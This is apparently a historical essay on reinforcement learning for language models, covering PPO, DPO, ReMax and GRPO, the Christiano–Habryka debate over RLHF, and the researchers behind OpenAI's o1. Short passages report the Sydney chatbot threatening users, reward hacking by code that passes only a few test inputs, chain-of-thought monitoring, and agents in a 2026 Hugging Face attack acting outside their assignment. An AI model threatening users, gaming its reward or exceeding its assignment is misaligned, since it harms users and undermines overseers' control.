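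Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to testing PPO's effect, because both models learned from human ratings but only the newer one used PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* had both models sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the older model was right 91.6 percent of the time and the newer one 87.2 percent. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30 percent more accurate than the older one. It also wrote better explanations of its choices in about 75 percent of 100 cases, and its poems rhymed. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

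These results suggest that PPO made the model easier to instruct and wordier, without adding much to what it could do with a good prompt. However, Scale had an interest in a good result because it had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, including their pre-training data.

Christiano thought the difference was modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its training as a conversational assistant for the public, its easy access, and people not knowing how much models had improved since GPT-3. He believed supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

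Later methods showed that researchers could drop PPO and still learn from comparisons. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. Solved for the reward, that formula gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + C(x)$$

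C(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so C(x) cancels, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\rho(A|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\rho(B|x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of A by 3 and lowered that of B by 2. The difference is 0.5, and the policy in effect predicts a 62 percent chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the policy itself until such predictions match people's choices, just as it would adjust a reward model.

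DPO therefore needs only two networks, the policy and the original model, while PPO needs four. Its developers reported that it matched or beat PPO on the Reddit summaries. But basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO keeps generating new text for the reward model to score. This difference may matter if the policy moves far from the texts people judged, since the Atari agents had done worst when all the labels came from early behavior.

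Other researchers kept the reward model and simplified the algorithm. Each episode ends after a single response, so there is no long sequence of events for a value network to evaluate. ReMax drops that network and compares the response's score with the score of the model's most likely response to the same prompt. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, every token in the response gets an advantage of +0.3. In 2025, ReMax and PPO did about equally well on the Reddit summaries.

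PPO was thus sufficient for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but probably not necessary. By 2022 OpenAI had used it on language models for three years, and PPO's inventor led ChatGPT's development, which largely explains the choice.

### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, to justify his work from 2017 to 2020 to people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good.

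His reasons went back to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it on those judgments. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well only until it could do serious damage. But the proposed remedies, such as debate, also involve learning from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that such learning could work. He had considered using only simulated feedback, until Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

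Christiano's account is further testimony that RLHF at OpenAI came from safety research. He was defending his own record, but his account matches the papers of the time and the remarks of Zaremba, who was outside the team.

Critics argued that RLHF had brought dangerous AI systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, made this argument in the comments. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had drawn about \$10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He wrote that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built such a training process except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people, so others would not soon have done the same. He later cited an estimate by the bank UBS that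 ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" yet, since imitation worked nearly as well. He argued that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important commercially. In his view, ChatGPT had revealed how good the models already were, and people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

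They disagreed less about the money after Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he estimated at \$200 billion to \$500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that \$10 billion of that was plausible. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models was a few days.

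Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened users. He took it as a sign of what happens when a company trains a chatbot without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter blamed poor supervised training instead, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

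Another reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued in his defense, then his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has value because it lets the next stage of research begin. By the same reasoning, causing harm sooner also matters, as he accepted when he wrote that the costs had to be weighed against the benefits.

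He thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that it came too early. Most of the safety research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with models the size of GPT-3, and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a model much smaller than the full GPT-3, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He conceded that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that did better at small scale.

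## Former game and robotics researchers on OpenAI's reasoning models, 2023–2026

The acknowledgements for ChatGPT list several people from the Dota 2 and robotic hand projects without their roles, but OpenAI's credits for o1 include roles. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in preview in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning is central to o1's training, and several of the people who ran that work had spent their first years at OpenAI on games and robots.

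### Who built o1

OpenAI's contributor list puts seven people under "Leadership" for the reasoning research. Four of them came from Dota or the robotic hand: Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Wojciech Zaremba and Jerry Tworek, the overall lead. Others from those projects appear further down:

| Person | Earlier work at OpenAI | Place on the o1 list |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | Dota 2, first robotic hand paper | Leadership, executive leadership |
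| Szymon Sidor | Dota 2, first robotic hand paper, Baselines | Leadership |
| Jerry Tworek | Rubik's Cube | Leadership (overall) |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Led the robotics team | Leadership, internal red teaming |
| Ilya Sutskever | Dota 2 | Foundational contributor |
| Ilge Akkaya | Rubik's Cube | Foundational contributor |
| Greg Brockman | Dota 2 | Executive leadership |
| Bob McGrew | Robotic hand | Executive leadership |
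| Christopher Hesse, David Farhi, Jie Tang | Dota 2 | Supporting leadership |
| Lilian Weng | Robotic hand | Supporting leadership, safety leadership |
| Bowen Baker | First robotic hand paper, hide-and-seek | Contributor, internal red teaming |

In a 2025 interview, transcribed in Ochtarcus' *How To Build The AGI Future*, McGrew said OpenAI had decided early on to credit as many people as it could. A name in the lower categories is therefore weak evidence of a major contribution. The four names among the seven research leaders are stronger evidence.

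None of the five PPO authors is on the o1 list. John Schulman had left for Anthropic a month before the release. Among the researchers listed, only Chelsea Voss, who worked on summarization, had co-written one of the main human-feedback papers, though Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, both foundational contributors, had worked on WebGPT. The leaders of o1 thus came more from games and robotics than from RLHF.

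Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024, when Sutskever left. In *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of OpenAI's podcast, he said that he sets the company's research roadmap, and Sidor described his own job as mostly individual technical work. In an undated blog post about the pair, Sam Altman credits them with scaling up reinforcement learning for Dota, leading the pre-training of GPT-4, and, with Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser, driving the first ideas behind the reasoning models. So both men spent years on pre-training between Dota and o1.

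Several of the others have left OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) reported in December 2024 that McGrew had left more than a month earlier, after six and a half years. Weng left in November 2024. *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026) reported that Tworek, who had run the Reasoning Models team, resigned in the first week of January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes him as wanting to try research that is "hard to do at OpenAI". Brockman is still the company's president.

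### A reward that a program can check

Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he joined OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that this training suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. His example was Sudoku, where finding the solution can take a long search but anyone can check a finished grid. If the question is what the capital of Bhutan is, extra thinking doesn't help, and checking an answer is as hard as giving one.

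OpenAI has not said whether it trained o1 on Sudoku, but the puzzle shows how a checkable reward works:

1. The model reads a puzzle with 30 clues. It writes a chain of thought and then a completed grid.
2. A program ignores the chain of thought. It checks that the grid keeps the 30 clues and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once.
3. If the grid passes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

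The reward comes from a program, without human comparisons or a network that estimates human preferences. The program gives a wrong grid no reward, whereas a contractor ranking two answers might prefer the one with the wrong grid if its explanation were clearer and more confident. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is mostly about rewards based on human preferences. Training with program-checked rewards is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in Lambert's Tülu 3 paper, according to Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025).

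In this respect the reasoning models are closer to OpenAI Five than to InstructGPT:

| | OpenAI Five | InstructGPT | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hand-written formula applied to the game | Reward model fitted to people's rankings | Check of the result, where one exists |
| Starting point | Random weights | GPT-3 after imitating demonstrations | Pretrained language model |
| One episode | A game of about 45 minutes | One response | A chain of thought, later with tools |
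| Algorithm | PPO | PPO with some pre-training mixed in | Undisclosed at OpenAI, GRPO at DeepSeek |

An automatic reward also affects how much scaling helps. In 2020, heavy optimization against a reward model made OpenAI's summaries worse. A Sudoku checker stays accurate however many grids it checks, so more rollouts can keep helping, as they did in Dota. But a program that tests code on only a few inputs can reward code that fails on others, the same problem as in CoastRunners.

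The reasoning models start from a pretrained language model, whereas the Dota agent and the robotic hand started from untrained networks. A Sudoku puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 empty cells, and filling them at random would give the right answer about once in 4.6 × 10⁴⁸ attempts (9⁵¹), so an untrained network would in practice never receive a reward. The Dota team dealt with the same problem by writing rules that awarded points for intermediate progress. A pretrained model doesn't need such points if it already gets some answers right, because training can then make the successful attempts more common.

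### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1, the number of rollouts, the computing power or the mix of training tasks. Akkaya told Sequoia Capital that the o1 models "are trained with RL to be able to think" and are fundamentally different from earlier language models. Her interviewer had acknowledged that the researchers could say only so much.

The history of OpenAI's reasoning models is better documented than the method used to train them. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021, after Anthropic's founders had left. Hunter Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and a model trained with the new method beat all the systems built for that purpose. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it stop, write that a step was wrong and go back, which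 he had not expected from a network that predicts one token after another.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results to the middle of 2023, in a project called RLSlow. He and Sidor spent the night of those results at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. According to the show notes for an interview with Ashvin Nair, Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, the original group had about a dozen people and grew to more than 300 as o1 became a product. Nair was an OpenAI intern in 2017 and now works at Cursor, which makes programming tools.

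Pachocki says OpenAI tries to reward the outcome of the reasoning without rewarding or punishing particular thoughts. He argues that training then gives the model no direct reason to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought, so people can monitor the text for signs of one. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable and secondarily to keep competitors from training on it.

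Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, appeared in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). The episode's description calls both RLHF and RLVR policy gradient methods, and says that the real innovation now lies in the data and in how far the reward signal can be trusted. PPO is a policy gradient method, so this is compatible with OpenAI using a descendant of PPO, but equally with many other algorithms.

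### GRPO, the published relative

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in the *DeepSeekMath* paper of February 2024 and used it for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model they released in January 2025. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and differs mainly by dropping the value network.

In place of that network's prediction, GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each result with the average:

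$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

- G is the number of attempts in the group.
- R_i is the reward for attempt i.
- Â_i is the advantage, which every token in attempt i receives.

Suppose the model tries the Sudoku eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. So the problems have to suit the model's current ability, much as automatic domain randomization made the robotic hand's task harder only as the policy improved.

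The formula is close to PPO2's advantage normalization. PPO2 applies it across a minibatch of unrelated steps, after the value network has made its estimates, while GRPO applies it across attempts at one problem and uses the result as the entire advantage estimate. The program also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training objective.

Dropping the value network saves a great deal of memory. With a checking program, GRPO keeps only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and a fixed reference copy. But every token in a successful attempt then gets the same credit, including those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. The Dota team could not have worked this way, because it trained on 34-second fragments of games, long before anyone had won, and needed the value network's predictions to judge them.

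### What the Dota veterans say they carried over

In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an interview for the podcast Before AGI, Pachocki recalled that much of OpenAI's effort in 2017 went into new reinforcement learning algorithms. He and Sidor, recent converts to deep learning, took what he called a slightly contrary approach. They built infrastructure to scale up the existing algorithm "very naively", expecting that it would break and that they would learn from how it broke. It didn't break, and they spent two years removing bottlenecks.

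Sidor said much the same at the time, which makes the story less likely to be a later embellishment. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, recorded in November 2017, he said that scaling algorithms the team had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve its results, and that a good engineer was worth more to the project than someone who spent months on "exotic models".

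McGrew has said that some robotics ideas "played into" language models, and he gave Ochtarcus a more specific account. He said Dota strengthened OpenAI's belief in scale, and the robotic hand added the idea that a sufficiently varied training environment would make a network generalize. After GPT-1 looked successful, by his account, the company applied both ideas to text, using larger models and more diverse data, and got GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. This connects Dota to pre-training, and to reasoning models only because they start from pretrained ones. McGrew also led the hand project, and nobody from the GPT-2 team has confirmed his account of where GPT-2's ideas came from.

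Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, directed the research on Dota, but his essay gives it less weight. He writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after consistent gains from scaling in several projects. A footnote lists these projects as self-play, robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", the scaling of recurrent networks to model language, the forerunner of GPT.

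These researchers describe an attitude of trying the simple method at a larger scale before inventing a new one. None of them says that o1 reused code from Rapid or that its algorithm came from the Dota project.

### Too early, or connected in hindsight

Brown argues that the first bet on reinforcement learning was sound but premature. He told Sequoia Capital that it was the most fashionable part of AI from about 2015 to 2019, when researchers wanted agents to learn from scratch. Many saw AlphaGo's use of human games as an impurity, although the program had got its start from them. They overlooked how much a network could learn from huge existing datasets. Many people lost faith in deep reinforcement learning after GPT-3 succeeded without it. o1 then showed that it works well when combined with a pretrained model. The Sudoku arithmetic supports him, since a network that never finds an answer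 can't learn from the reward.

According to Nair's show notes, Sutskever and Pachocki already believed that reinforcement learning would work on language models before small prototypes showed surprisingly accurate mathematical reasoning. The Org's *Jakub Pachocki*, an unverified directory entry, lists him as leading a "Reasoning Team" in 2019, straight after Dota. If that is right, there was almost no gap between Dota and the reasoning work.

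But much of the evidence fits a looser connection between the earlier research and the reasoning models. Akkaya joined the robotics team because she thought robots were the way to general intelligence. She said she has been wrong about the path several times, and that the reasoning approach was not obvious to her "for the longest time". Brown's model for a machine that thinks before it acts was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which also drew Pachocki and Sidor to AI before either had worked on Dota. Nair thinks most reinforcement learning research from 2017 to 2022 did not work out, because researchers tuned their methods to benchmarks and preferred complicated ideas to simple ones that generalize. His criticism does not apply to OpenAI Five, which used a simple method at scale, but it implies that o1 could have drawn on little else from the field in those years.

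Experience with Dota was not necessary for building a reasoning model, though it may help to explain why OpenAI persisted long enough to build the first. DeepSeek is the best test of this, because its researchers had no part in Dota or Dactyl and released a comparable reasoning model four months after o1's preview. McGrew notes that the technique spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months, after OpenAI had worked on it for years. Those companies had the large advantage of knowing that it worked. Sidor's remark about scaling existing algorithms dates from 2017, before o1, but the accounts of persistence from Brown, McGrew and Nair's show notes all came after o1's release, so hindsight may have influenced them.

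### Tasks without an answer key, 2025–2026

o1-preview could not use tools. OpenAI gave o3, released in April 2025, full access to the tools in ChatGPT, and the model could call them in the middle of its chain of thought. McGrew said the team had wanted this from the start of o1 and had needed six months to implement it. Episodes grew longer and began to resemble games again, because a search or a program run changes what the model sees next.

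Reinforcement learning is harder to extend to work that no program can grade. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes how its use for models such as GPT-5.5 has moved from mathematics and programming contests to messy professional tasks. In an April 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki discussed the same move towards longer tasks that are harder to verify. In his September essay, he concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

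Pachocki writes that OpenAI also scores a model's behavior during reinforcement learning against a preference model or a written specification, usually with another AI as the judge. This is much closer to RLHF than to a program that checks Sudoku solutions. He calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations came up in training. In the summer's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but did other things outside their assignment that went against the values they had learned elsewhere.

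By September 2026 OpenAI was using the resulting agents for its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August since counting began in January 2025, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Pachocki expects models to drive more and more of their own development if nothing changes. He also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.
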